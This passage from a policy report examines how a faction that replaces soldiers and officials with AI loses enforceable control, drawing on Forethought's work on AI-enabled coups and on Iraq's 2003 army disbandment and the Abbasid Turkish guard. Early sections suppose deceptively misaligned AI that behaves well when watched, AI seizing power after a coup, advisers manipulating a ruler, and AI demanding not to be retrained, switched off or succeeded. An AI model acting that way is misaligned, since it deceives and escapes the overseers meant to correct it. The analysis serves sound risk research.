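# Replacing Human Enforcers with AI: When a Faction Can No Longer Override Its Own Machines

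## Why a ruler needs enforcers, and what changes when they are machines

Enforcers are the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders. Every government has needed large numbers of them, and because they are people, they can refuse an order, delay it, leak it or change sides. Artificial intelligence (AI) could allow machines to take over the work, with autonomous weapons replacing soldiers and AI systems replacing clerks, inspectors and police analysts. Most writing on the subject concerns the danger to everyone else, which is that a small group that no longer needed human helpers could seize a state and keep it. The small group also faces a danger. If it dismisses its human enforcers and the machines later stop obeying, it has nobody left to send against them.

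In this report, a faction is any such group, inside or outside the government, whether it already holds power over a state or only seeks it. Overriding an enforcer means stopping, disarming or replacing it against its will. A faction can ordinarily override one general by sending another, but this becomes difficult when there is no other general to send.

### What human enforcers can withhold

A dictatorship, like any large undertaking, needs many people, and somebody has to convince them that it is good, or at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

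*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. First, a government cannot badly mistreat its forces, or the part of the population from which it recruits them, because the forces can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Second, a single officer or a whole service may use their discretion to refuse an order. Civil servants also have discretion, and can interpret an instruction narrowly, refuse it, or tell a journalist about it.

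None of this requires the enforcers to be especially principled. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained why in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing their countrymen and to end up on the winning side, so whether each one obeys depends on what he expects the others to do. A regime that every soldier dislikes can last for years if every soldier expects the rest to defend it. It can also fall very quickly if a plotter captures the radio station and the main government buildings and announces that the army has already changed sides, because soldiers who believe the announcement may then change sides too. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough to do this, provided that the other soldiers do not know what one another think.

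Rulers therefore have to work to keep their enforcers' support. Davidson points out that would-be autocrats can rarely grab power openly, because they need a justification their supporters can rally behind. He gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power in a coup handed it back to a more democratic government after discontent spread through the society the soldiers belonged to.

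An autocrat has most reason to fear the subordinates he most needs. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari observes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

A ruler with enough other income can do without taxpayers but still needs soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which can neglect their taxpayers because they live off oil or similar income. These governments still spend part of that income on keeping the army and the social elite loyal.

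The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could end this last dependence. In a passage of *On Violence* reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and a net of informers, whereas robot soldiers would let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) cited a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was wrong by at least half a century, which is a reason to treat dates in this field with caution, but the error has no bearing on what would follow if the machines did arrive.

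### Why a faction would prefer machines

The fullest account of what would follow is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other skills useful for taking power, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. No such systems existed when the three wrote in April 2025. Experts disagreed about whether and when they would arrive, but many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that they would in five or ten years, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered the prospect likely enough to study.

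Forethought names three things that would make a coup easier. A leader could openly have an AI workforce built to be loyal to him alone, by insisting that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Someone could build in a secret loyalty, so that the systems passed every test but served that person when called upon. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan everyone else. Open loyalty to one leader matters most here because it makes human enforcers dispensable. Forethought expects that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even the closest allies who had helped carry it out.

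Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome without a coup. States serve their people's interests, they argue, largely because they need those people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Elections are a more visible tie, but perhaps a weaker one. As AI systems take over the work, states need their people less and become less tied to their interests, even if nobody plans it. Rivalry between states encourages the shift to AI, as do cost and speed. They add that AI officials appeal to rulers in particular because, "if successfully controlled", such officials do not take bribes, build up a personal following or object on grounds of conscience. A faction that has dismissed everyone else depends heavily on that condition being met.

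### How an AI system comes to have aims nobody intended

Developers train an AI system rather than writing down its aims as rules. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network produces an output, a scoring procedure rates it, and an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make highly rated outputs more likely. After enough repetitions the system scores well, but the score measures only behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a ministry trains a policing system and rewards it whenever the reports from its district show no disorder. The resulting system might aim to keep the streets quiet, to keep disorder out of the reports, or to do whatever stops its supervisors from altering it. Systems with any of these aims act alike while the supervisors check carefully, but they may behave differently once the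 checking stops or the situation is new. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and deceptively misaligned if it also behaves well under observation to avoid correction. Nobody yet has a reliable way to determine a system's aims from its numbers.

A misaligned system, unlike a secretly loyal one, pursues aims that no human intended. The difference matters little to a faction relying on it, because in both cases the army serves aims other than the faction's.

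### The argument in steps

Put together, these points make a short argument about the faction's own position.

1. Human enforcers are a threat to the faction, because they can refuse its orders or remove it. This is an empirical claim, and a well-supported one: Forethought's authors count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.
2. AI systems that can do the enforcers' work let the faction dismiss them, and it does so. This too is empirical, but it is a forecast. No faction has yet made the full replacement.
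3. The dismissed people were also the faction's means of acting against the AI systems. This is empirical and depends on the case. It fails wherever some other means would do the job, such as a cut-off switch that works or an ally's army close at hand.
4. The faction's control now rests on the AI systems' willingness to obey. This is a conclusion, and it follows if steps 2 and 3 are true.

"Willingness" implies no feelings. It means only that the systems do carry out the orders they receive, for whatever reason.

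The conclusion does not depend on the AI being misaligned. A faction that cannot override its machines is exposed even if they obey perfectly for fifty years, though it would never find out. Misalignment determines whether the exposure does any harm. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a president who knows an AI system is misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army, but one who wrongly believes it is loyal may well do so, stage the coup, and thereby lay the groundwork for the AI to take power later. Forethought's report likewise says that a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves. If the developers have solved the alignment problem, Davidson expects the president to stay in charge indefinitely, which would be a different catastrophe for everyone else.

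Step 3 is likely to draw most of the disagreement, but there is reason to doubt that even a prudent faction, seeing the danger, could keep some people back to watch the machines. Finnveden argues that whoever attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time, because most humans oppose the plan. An honest inspector of the robot army would also see what it was for. The plan itself would therefore leave the faction short of overseers before it dismissed anyone.

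The argument is strongest for a faction in the middle of a power grab. An established government that most of the country accepts could recruit overseers in the ordinary way, and even hated dictators have found some people willing to serve them. Finnveden qualifies the claim with "easily", and a small, well-paid corps of loyalists might get round the difficulty. But this would put armed people close to the ruler, which recreates the threat in step 1. The faction would also still need engineers to maintain the systems, and they would have leverage of their own. Years of good service from the AIs would not settle whether the faction could do without such a corps, since researchers dispute whether an AI's obedience after a coup proves anything about its aims.

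Another reply to step 3 is that the faction could set some machines against others, which might work if the machines were independent. Forethought doubts that they would be, because a developer with a long lead may have its AI design most of a country's military systems, and hurried designers reuse the same software. Forethought raises this as a weakness that hackers could exploit, but it applies equally to disobedience. The risk is a common failure, in which many machines fail or disobey together because they share a model, a supplier or a command link. Soldiers have different loyalties and grudges, so a ruler can usually find some who will act against the rest, but copies of one model may not be divided in this way. Davidson suggests that a coup plotter needs only a tenth of the machines if the rest respond to a crisis by doing nothing, and the same is true if that tenth is acting for itself.

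Harari worries that an AI could gain control of a dictator without ever disobeying him. He says every autocrat's greatest fear is a subordinate who becomes more powerful than he is and whom he does not know how to control, and a dictator who adopts AI takes on just such a subordinate. Where one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. Courtiers have long known how to manipulate a suspicious ruler, and an AI adviser could learn to do it too. In a separate short talk, Harari calls this kind of takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion, and easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. He thinks the only thing still missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

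The Roman record supports the claim about subordinates well. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because generals and court officials had ambitions of their own from the start, and it is an open question whether an AI system would have any. Still, Harari identifies a weakness that a reserve of loyal troops would not fix, because an adviser could talk the ruler out of using them.

### Nominal and enforceable control

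A hypothetical president relies on 20,000 armed police robots to control her capital. She may have kept an infantry brigade, with its own vehicles, radios and ammunition, to guard the depots where the robots recharge, or she may have disbanded it because she feared its commander. The two situations look the same as long as the robots obey her. The difference matters when she orders them away from the parliament building and they stay. With the brigade, she can close the depots and wait for the batteries to run down, but without it she has no soldiers to do this and can only repeat the order.

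Both presidents have nominal control, which is the recognised right to give orders, whether or not they could overcome disobedience. Only the president with the brigade has enforceable control, which is nominal control backed by the means to override disobedience. The brigade is her fallback force, which is the people and equipment a ruler could still use if the main enforcers refused. If she disbands it and later changes her mind, the rebuild time matters. This is how long it takes to raise a working fallback force once the old one has gone.

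Obedience alone is poor evidence of enforceable control, since it looks the same whether or not the ruler could enforce it. The difference shows only when an order is refused, and by then it is late to start recruiting human enforcers. Because no faction has yet replaced its enforcers completely, the available evidence comes from rulers who disbanded an army or came under the control of one, and from governments that have automated part of the work. Human guards are an imperfect stand-in for machines because they grow old, quarrel among themselves and can be bribed individually. Their history can still show how rulers lose the means to override their enforcers and what it takes to regain them. The same three questions apply to each case.

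A force counts as the ruler's remaining fallback only if it could have fought or worked without the main enforcers' help, so a regiment that existed only on paper does not count.

A ruler who can raise a new force in a month is in a stronger position than one who needs ten years, especially if the existing enforcers can see the new force coming and have good reason to stop it.

An enforcer can wait until the ruler depends on it, then demand better terms because it cannot be replaced. Economists call this tactic hold-up. A palace guard in that position can ask for higher pay or a say in who rules next. An AI system might have no use for money, so its equivalent demand would be that nobody retrain it, switch it off or build its successor.

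## Iraq after 2003: disbanding an army and rebuilding it

In the spring of 2003 a US-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, and the victors set up the Coalition Provisional Authority to govern Iraq. Its head, the American diplomat L. Paul Bremer, reached Baghdad on 12 May with full executive, legislative and judicial power. Eleven days later he signed Order No. 2, which abolished the Iraqi army. Within months the Authority badly needed Iraqi soldiers, and by September 2012 the United States had spent $24.3 billion on new Iraqi forces, including police. Several inquiries and many participants have described the episode in detail, so it gives a fair idea of how long a state takes to replace its enforcers and which parts take longest.

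### What the order dissolved, and who decided

The Coalition Provisional Authority (2003) listed the dissolved bodies in an annex to the order, including the defence ministry, the intelligence services, the army, navy and air force, the Republican Guard, Saddam's bodyguards, the militia of his Ba'ath Party and the National Olympic Committee. The order cancelled all military ranks, released the conscripts and dismissed everyone else. It promised a termination payment without fixing the amount, and denied it to senior party members. Anyone who had held the rank of colonel or above was presumed to be a senior party member unless he could prove otherwise. This presumption affected many officers who were not senior members. Walter Slocombe, the former Pentagon official who drafted the order, later said that only about a tenth of Iraq's brigadier generals belonged to the party's top four ranks,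 according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war.

About 500,000 men lost their positions, about 300,000 of them conscripts. Bremer told the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the order had left roughly 230,000 officers and non-commissioned officers (sergeants and corporals) without work. The police kept their jobs because Jay Garner, the retired general whom Bremer replaced, persuaded him to take the interior ministry off the list of institutions to be dissolved.

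The order reversed American policy. In March 2003, before the invasion, President George W. Bush had backed a plan to keep part of the Iraqi army and reform it. Slocombe and senior Pentagon officials abandoned the plan in the weeks after Baghdad fell. Rumsfeld approved the order on 19 May, and Bremer briefed the president on 22 May, the day before signing it. Bremer (2007) set out this sequence in *How I Didn’t Dismantle Iraq’s Army* to refute the belief that he had acted alone, and quoted a note in which Bush offered him full support.

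Bremer is right about that, but few people outside the Pentagon had a chance to object. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, recalled that there had been no meeting on the question. "You couldn't even tell who had decided it", he said, in a remark the Iraq Inquiry quotes. Pfiffner concludes in *US Blunders in Iraq* that the vice president most likely made the decision. Sir Kevin Tebbit, the senior civil servant at Britain's defence ministry, told the Inquiry that he knew of no prior discussion with the British. Yet Slocombe had described the plan to the British defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, ten days before the order, and the minutes contain no objection from Hoon.

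Several American commanders went along with the order because they misunderstood it, and nobody corrected them. They expected to recall large parts of the old army within months, but Bremer and Slocombe meant to raise three divisions over about two years.

### Had the army already gone?

Bremer and Slocombe's main defence is that there was no army left to disband. On 17 April General John Abizaid, deputy commander of American forces in the region, reported that no organised Iraqi units remained. The soldiers had gone home, partly because American leaflets had urged them to stop fighting, and looters then emptied the bases. In Fox News' *Pentagon Plans for Iraq Army Dissolved in Chaos*, Slocombe described looters carrying off toilet fixtures, water pipes and latrine tiles, which left nowhere to house or feed a recalled unit. Lieutenant General Jonathon Riley, a British officer who helped train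 the new army, told the Iraq Inquiry that the old army had disbanded itself by the time of the order.

They also argued that most Iraqis would have resisted a recall. Saddam's officers came largely from the Sunni Arab minority, while most of the conscripts were Shia. Bremer told Lopez in a National Review interview that the Shia conscripts would not have returned to an army they hated. In an interview excerpted on a blog, The Middle Ground (2006), he said that Kurdish leaders had told him they would secede if he recalled the army, and that the Shia would probably have stopped cooperating and might have revolted. A recalled army would also have been very top-heavy. Slocombe counted 11,000 Iraqi generals against 300 in the US Army, although his figure seems to have included colonels and men who had in effect retired.

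The claim that the army had dissolved is true of its units but much less true of its people. Colonel Paul Hughes, the American liaison with what remained of the army, was in touch with officers who had registered 137,000 former soldiers for a $20 emergency payment. American brigade commanders had begun to reassemble units through their old leaders. Tebbit accepted that the army had disappeared but told the Iraq Inquiry that its 10,000 officers had not. General Sir John Reith, who ran Britain's overseas operations, said that there was still some structure to build on and that the order meant starting from scratch. The register shows that somebody knew who these men were and how to reach them, but it does not prove that a recall would have worked, because men who signed up for $20 might not have been willing to fight for an occupying power.

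The defence is also weak because, if the army had already gone, an order dissolving it could do little except end the men's legal status, pay and prospects. Losing these was what angered them. Bremer wanted the order mainly to signal that Saddam's system would not return.

The argument about Shia and Kurdish feeling is better, but it counts only against recalling the old army whole, under its old commanders. Bremer could also have put all the soldiers on inactive status, kept paying them, and called back individuals after checking their pasts. The Authority eventually did something close to this, but only after telling the men they were dismissed. Iraqi opinion was less uniform than Bremer implies. Some of the Iraqi leaders who met him on 16 May wanted a wider purge that included the army. But by 20 June most of the leading Iraqis he consulted, including Shia Islamists, wanted regular pay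 for the ex-soldiers, as the Iraq Inquiry reports. Ali Allawi, later defence minister, thought that even many Shia respected the army as part of the Iraqi state. The Kurdish threat to secede is harder to assess because the account comes from Bremer himself.

Bremer's best evidence is the police, whom the Authority kept and who did worse than the new army. Writing in 2007, Bremer called the army Iraq's most effective and trusted force and the police unreliable and mistrusted. Lieutenant General Sir Robert Fry, another British witness, told the Iraq Inquiry that the army, because it was created from nothing, had avoided some of the flaws that the police carried over. The comparison is imperfect because Saddam had deprived the police of equipment and training long before 2003, and large-scale retraining started only late that autumn. Even so, it is evidence against assuming that a ruler who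 keeps the old enforcers has a fallback force, since they may be corrupt, incompetent or loyal to someone else.

### Where the dismissed men went

Within days, crowds of former soldiers gathered outside the Authority's headquarters and at American bases across the country to demand their pay. In Mosul, Iraq's main northern city, Iraqi policemen shot a protester dead, and crowds wounded eighteen American soldiers in two days of rioting. The order did not provide for collecting weapons, and most career soldiers still had theirs. A marine who was fighting in Iraq at the time wrote in The New York Times' *More Finger-Pointing Over Iraq* (2007), in reply to Bremer's article, that Bremer had released more than 400,000 heavily armed men.

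On 15 June Bremer warned Rumsfeld that the discontent of respected men with weapons training and networks of contacts was a significant threat. On 23 June the Authority announced monthly stipends for most former career soldiers, and it began paying them in July, although it could no longer use them as an army. The payments came late partly because the Authority did not obtain the old army's personnel roster until mid-June. The Southeast Missourian's *Dissolving Iraqi army was costly decision* put the stipends at $50 to $150 a month. Once the Authority promised to pay, the organised protests stopped, and coalition intelligence dropped "former officers" from its categories of threat.

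No one knows how many of these men joined the insurgency. Hoon told the Iraq Inquiry that some attacks grew more sophisticated as former military people took part, and that the order had to some extent fuelled the insurgency. In RSIS's *Where did ISIS come from*, the insurgency specialist Ahmed Hashim calls the decision "absolutely critical" in turning low-level violence into a full insurgency. But Sir John Sawers, Britain's representative in Baghdad in 2003, told the inquiry that the order may have made matters worse in some areas but was not the root of the insurgency.

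These are informed judgements, not based on a count of who fought. Insurgent groups were offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier and $500 to disable an armoured vehicle, but nobody recorded how many of those who accepted had served under Saddam. Biographies give firmer evidence about a few individuals. Samir al-Khlifawi, a former colonel in Saddam's air defence force, became one of the chief planners of the jihadist group Islamic State, and other former officers held senior posts in it. A few trained organisers can matter more than thousands of riflemen, so disbanding the army could have done great harm even if most of the dismissed men stayed at home. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the occupation itself, or of Bremer's order of the previous week, which barred senior Ba'athists from public employment and fell hardest on the same Sunni families.

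### Raising new forces in a hurry

The first plan called for a modest army of about 40,000 soldiers, in three light infantry divisions, by early 2006. Its first phase would cost $173 million, and the army was to defend the borders and stay out of internal security. Major General Paul Eaton, the American officer in charge of training, learned of his assignment on 9 May 2003 and started with a handful of staff. His plan relied on American drill sergeants, but Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, never ordered any to go. He eventually borrowed seven officers for two weeks. The Iraq Inquiry concludes that the United States and Britain had no coherent strategy for reforming Iraq's security forces at any time between 2003 and 2009. Some of the delay that followed was therefore due to bad planning, and a better-prepared ruler might have avoided it.

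As the insurgency spread, Rumsfeld ordered Eaton to finish all 27 planned battalions by September 2004, two years early, and the budget rose to $2.2 billion. American commanders raised a separate Iraqi Civil Defence Corps of lightly armed auxiliaries, who received little training and worked alongside American units. By April 2004 the corps had 36,000 members.

The rush gave power to whoever could supply men. International Crisis Group's *Iraq* (2003) described shortened training and a recruitment system in which political parties, tribal chiefs and provincial governors promoted their allies by recommending them as candidates. Officials were also considering whether to recruit from the parties' militias. A government with a working army could have refused these candidates, but the Authority needed men quickly and let other people's followers into its new forces. Militias later infiltrated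 the interior ministry, which led to killings in 2004 and 2005.

The new army faced its first serious test in April 2004, when Sunni insurgents and a Shia militia rose up at almost the same time. American commanders ordered the army's second battalion to help the marines retake Fallujah. As its convoy passed through a Shia district of Baghdad, a crowd told the soldiers that it was immoral to attack fellow Iraqis. Gunfire wounded seven soldiers, and the convoy turned back. That night, as helicopters waited to fly the battalion to Fallujah, about 70 soldiers refused to go, and the senior American adviser called off the move. Eaton dismissed the 70 and replaced the battalion commander and three company commanders. The soldiers had some justification for refusing, because they had enlisted to defend Iraq against foreign armies.

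The Civil Defence Corps did worse. Up to 12,000 of its members deserted between 2 and 16 April, including 49 per cent of those in Baghdad and 82 per cent of those in western Iraq. The police lost nearly 3,000 men in a week. On paper Iraq had 200,000 security personnel, of whom no more than 5,000 were fully trained and equipped.

After these failures the United States spent far more. Congress created a dedicated fund in 2005 with an initial $5.4 billion. The army and police together had more than 560,000 trained members by December 2008 and about 930,000 by the end of 2011. In late 2008 the American military rated 175 of the defence ministry's 179 battalions as conducting operations, but all of them still relied on the coalition for intelligence, transport and supply. So five years after the order, Iraq still had no fallback force of its own.

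### What money could not buy quickly

Recruits were easy to hire. Police applicants usually outnumbered the places in training schools, even during the worst of the violence. Slow contracts and sabotage delayed equipment and buildings, but both were delivered, including 140 American tanks for $810 million and about $4 billion worth of bases.

Experienced leaders were much harder to find. Lieutenant General Sir John Kiszely, the senior British officer in Iraq from late 2004, told the Iraq Inquiry that many Iraqi commanders were far less competent than their rank implied, which he put down to starting from scratch. A school can train a private in weeks, but a good sergeant or battalion commander needs many years of service. As late as 2008, 30 per cent or more of the army's senior posts were vacant. The army eventually turned back to the men Bremer had dismissed. By the end of that year, a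 new programme had brought in almost 100,000 Saddam-era officers and non-commissioned officers, about 85 per cent of them non-commissioned. The Authority had already done something similar on a smaller scale with civilians, rehiring several thousand teachers it had purged as Ba'athists.

The rehiring shows that dismissed men keep much of their skill for at least five years, which is encouraging for any ruler who regrets a mass dismissal. But it depended on conditions that will not last indefinitely: the men were still young enough to serve, they needed the money, and the state could find them.

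Pay alone also did not secure soldiers' willingness to stay and fight. Even in the better years, more than 3 per cent of the army went absent without leave each month. If none of them came back, a unit that took in no recruits would lose about 30 per cent of its strength in a year. Many soldiers joined an army that was a few years old, served a government that half the country distrusted, and barely knew their officers.

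Supply and maintenance lagged furthest behind. American auditors examined three orders for support to the Iraqi army, which totalled $628 million, and found that officials had modified them 161 times, adding $420 million to the cost. The orders were meant to teach Iraqis to run their own workshops and depots, but the defence ministry declined to take them over. Americans described the Iraqi approach to equipment as "use it till it breaks". The army had little reason to learn maintenance while American contractors were there to repair everything.

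Record-keeping never caught up with the rest of the rebuilding effort. When American officials planned to take over police training in 2010, they found that nobody had formally assessed what the police could do, despite seven years of American funding. The interior ministry's payroll included many "ghost employees", who drew wages but did no work. A government with such unreliable records cannot be sure how large its forces are, and can easily assume from a long payroll that it has human forces to fall back on.

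### Mosul, June 2014

American troops left Iraq in December 2011. Two and a half years later, Islamic State attacked Mosul with a first wave of perhaps 1,500 fighters and took the city in less than a week. Official rolls listed about 25,000 soldiers and police there, but Iraqi officials later said the true number was at most 10,000. Senior commanders fled, their men followed, and the attackers took the army's American vehicles.

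In November 2014 the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that an investigation had found 50,000 soldiers on the payroll of four divisions who did not serve. Some did not exist, and others stayed at home and let their officers keep part of their wages. The number equals a quarter of the army's listed strength at the end of 2011. Officers profited from each missing man, so they had good reason to hide the gaps from the government that depended on them.

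Order No. 2 contributed indirectly to the defeat eleven years later. It removed a professional officer corps and left later governments to rebuild one amid a civil war, when loyalty to the right party counted for more than competence. Other causes were more direct. Abadi's predecessor, Nouri al-Maliki, had filled senior commands with loyalists and alienated many of Mosul's Sunni residents, and corruption would have weakened a long-established army too.

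The government's weakness in 2014 strengthened the bargaining position of other armed groups. Shia militias, several backed by Iran, helped to stop the advance towards Baghdad, and in 2016 parliament gave them legal standing as part of the state's forces. The Americans had earlier struck a similar bargain with Sunni tribes. From 2007 they paid almost 100,000 mostly Sunni men, under some 780 agreements with local leaders, to guard roads and neighbourhoods and to stop fighting the coalition. Both arrangements worked in the short run, but they were also cases of hold-up in a loose sense, since the armed groups obtained terms that a government with a sound army would have had little reason to grant.

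Iraq's forces did recover, and they retook Mosul in July 2017 after nine months of fighting, with American air support. The Counter-Terrorism Service, a small force that American special forces had trained closely for years, did much of the hardest fighting. It had grown from a unit of little more than 4,000 men in 2007, which suggests that a ruler can build a reliable force faster by keeping it small.

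### How far the comparison carries

As a foreign occupier, the Authority always had another army in Iraq, the coalition troops, who numbered about 130,000 in the spring of 2004. When the second battalion refused to go to Fallujah, the marines went without it. Bremer did not command the coalition troops, and he had worried about their number from the start, because American commanders had planned to cut them to fewer than 30,000 by the autumn of 2003. Abizaid stopped the withdrawal in July 2003. If he had been unable to, the Authority would have lost most of the coalition troops soon after dissolving the Iraqi army. A faction that had replaced all its human enforcers would have no other army to use.

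The American army also wanted the new Iraqi army to succeed, because each working Iraqi battalion brought the Americans closer to leaving. It provided the instructors, guarded the training bases and paid for the rifles. In this respect, a faction trying to raise human soldiers again after its machines had disobeyed would probably face a harder task than the Americans did in Iraq. It might need those same machines to guard the recruits, and they could refuse or prevent the recruitment altogether.

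In other respects, the Iraq case overstates the difficulty of rebuilding a force. The occupiers knew little about the country, few of them spoke Arabic, and they were recruiting during an insurgency. A faction rebuilding in its own country, with intact records and a population that broadly accepted it, could expect to do better.

The loss was also not permanent. The time needed to rebuild depended on what the new force had to be able to do. The first battalion finished its training in October 2003, less than five months after the order. Units that could fight with American support were common by 2008, and by 2017 Iraqi forces could retake a large city, though still with foreign air support. The case is good evidence that replacing an army is slow and very expensive, but it is not an example of a ruler who could not do it at all.

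## The Abbasid caliphs and their Turkish guard, 833–892

In a much older case, also in Iraq, the rulers kept their army but lost command of it. The Abbasid caliphs, who claimed to lead all Muslims as kinsmen of the Prophet Muhammad, governed an empire from North Africa to Central Asia. In the 830s the caliph al-Mu'tasim made Turkish soldiers from Central Asia the core of his army and let the older regiments decline. In 861 Turkish soldiers murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years they and their commanders brought down at least three of his successors.

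Most of the detail comes from the chronicler al-Tabari, who was a young man at the time and spent much of his life in Baghdad. He drew on eyewitnesses, but educated people in Baghdad tended to look down on the Turks. Schull (2004), reviewing Matthew S. Gordon's *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords*, a leading modern history of the guard, faults Gordon for taking al-Tabari's facts without considering his prejudices. The sequence of events is fairly certain, but the motives and the sums of money are less so.

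### Soldiers without local ties

The Abbasids took power in 750 with an army from Khurasan, a region in and beyond north-eastern Iran, and its soldiers' descendants still served them in Baghdad sixty years later. That army split when two sons of the caliph Harun al-Rashid fought a civil war. According to the Ashmolean's *Abbasid Ceramics*, the war showed that a caliph needed soldiers who were loyal to him personally and had no part in religious or other quarrels. A third son, al-Mu'tasim, began acquiring such soldiers while his brother was still caliph. He bought Turks from owners in Baghdad and later from Central Asia, and had a guard of about 4,000 around the time he came to the throne in 833. He later added Slavs and Berbers. *Abbasid Ceramics* gives a reported total of nearly 70,000, but medieval writers often exaggerated army sizes.

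The recruits had no land, relatives or followers in Iraq. They depended on al-Mu'tasim for pay, housing and protection from a population that disliked them. Historians disagree about whether the Turks were slaves. Gordon argues that they were slaves whom the caliphs had bought or captured. Schull replies that the sources call them by a word for free Muslim clients, and that they drew salaries and held high office. Either way, al-Mu'tasim relied more on their isolation than on any legal title to them.

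The older forces lost pay and position. In 833 al-Mu'tasim ordered the governor of Egypt to strike the Arab soldiers there off the payroll, and they rebelled and were defeated. In 838 several commanders from the old army plotted to put his nephew on the throne. Al-Mu'tasim discovered the plot and executed the ringleaders, and Turkish generals such as Ashinas gained from the purge. At this stage the Turks were a successful counterweight, because they let the caliph override an army he did not trust. The danger came later, when he and his successors had no comparable force to use against the Turks.

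One older force did survive. The Tahirids, an Iranian family who governed Khurasan for the caliphs, also governed Baghdad and kept soldiers there.

### The move to Samarra

Novák (1995), in *Die „Samarra'-Zeit" als Wendepunkt der islamischen Geschichte*, describes increasingly frequent violence between the people of Baghdad and the new army's troops, whom they considered brutal and barbaric, until the caliph felt threatened. In 836 al-Mu'tasim moved the court to Samarra, a new city about 125 kilometres up the Tigris. The regiments received separate quarters with their own mosques, markets and baths. The geographer al-Ya'qubi adds that the caliph bought slave women as wives for the Turks and forbade them to marry local people.

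The arrangement kept the soldiers away from Baghdad's crowds, but it also left the caliph living among the soldiers, several days' march from the Tahirid garrison that might have protected him. The Turks had arrived without local ties, but they soon developed interests of their own. SUNY Press' *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords* describes how the caliphs settled them with land grants and appointments to office. Within a generation, by 861, the leading commanders had estates, provinces and sons to provide for. The general Bugha the Elder passed his offices to his son Musa, and another general, Wasif, was succeeded by his son Salih.

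### From the murder of al-Mutawakkil to 870

Officials and Turkish commanders met in 847 and made al-Mutawakkil caliph, and he spent much of his reign trying to free himself from the commanders. He had one early success in 849, when he got the Tahirid governor to arrest Itakh, then the most powerful commander, in Baghdad, away from Itakh's own troops. Itakh died in prison. The caliph could still override a single general when he had other soldiers to make the arrest and could choose where it happened.

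Al-Mutawakkil's later attempts to weaken the Turkish guard were slower and easier to see. He recruited Arabs and other non-Turkish troops as a counterweight and attached many of them to a younger son, al-Mu'tazz. This gave the guard a reason to strike, and time to do so before the new troops could protect him. He also publicly humiliated his eldest son and heir, al-Muntasir, and in 861 he ordered the confiscation of the estates of Wasif, a Turkish commander. That December, Turkish guards killed him at a late-night drinking party, probably with al-Muntasir's knowledge.

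| Caliph | Reign | Who put him on the throne | How the reign ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| al-Muntasir | 861–862 | The officers who had killed his father | He died after six months, of illness or poison |
| al-Musta'in | 862–866 | Turkish commanders | He abdicated after a siege, and his successor had him killed |
| al-Mu'tazz | 866–869 | The troops at Samarra | Unpaid soldiers deposed him, and he died in their custody |
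| al-Muhtadi | 869–870 | Turkish commanders | Turkish troops defeated and killed him |
| al-Mu'tamid | 870–892 | Turkish commanders | He died in office |

The commanders first sought safety by making al-Muntasir remove two of his brothers from the succession, because they feared that either might avenge their father, al-Mutawakkil. When al-Muntasir died, they passed over all of al-Mutawakkil's sons for the same reason and chose a cousin, al-Musta'in. One of the commanders, Utamish, became vizier, the head of the administration. Soldiers who were short of pay and believed he was emptying the treasury killed him in 863.

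In 865 al-Musta'in had the best fallback force of any caliph in these years, the Tahirid garrison in Baghdad. After a feud among the Turks, he escaped to the city with Wasif and another commander, Bugha the Younger. The governor, Muhammad ibn Abdallah, built walls and armed volunteers. The troops left in Samarra then took al-Mu'tazz out of confinement, proclaimed him caliph and besieged Baghdad for most of a year. The city held, but money and food ran short, and Muhammad negotiated a settlement that required al-Musta'in to abdicate. The garrison could hold off the Turks, but it obeyed the governor, whose interests no longer matched the caliph's once the siege became too expensive.

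Al-Mu'tazz tried to play the soldiers off against one another by favouring regiments from the west and from Farghana, a valley in Central Asia, over the Turks. Unpaid soldiers killed Wasif in 867, and the caliph had Bugha the Younger executed the following year. Removing commanders did not reduce the wage bill, which al-Tabari put at 200 million dirhams in 866, or two years of the empire's land tax. In July 869 the regiments al-Mu'tazz had tried to divide united to demand their pay. By al-Tabari's account they would have settled for 50,000 dinars, but al-Mu'tazz did not have it. His mother said she did not either, though Wasif's son Salih later found about a million dinars that she had hidden. The soldiers dragged al-Mu'tazz out, beat him and locked him up without food or water.

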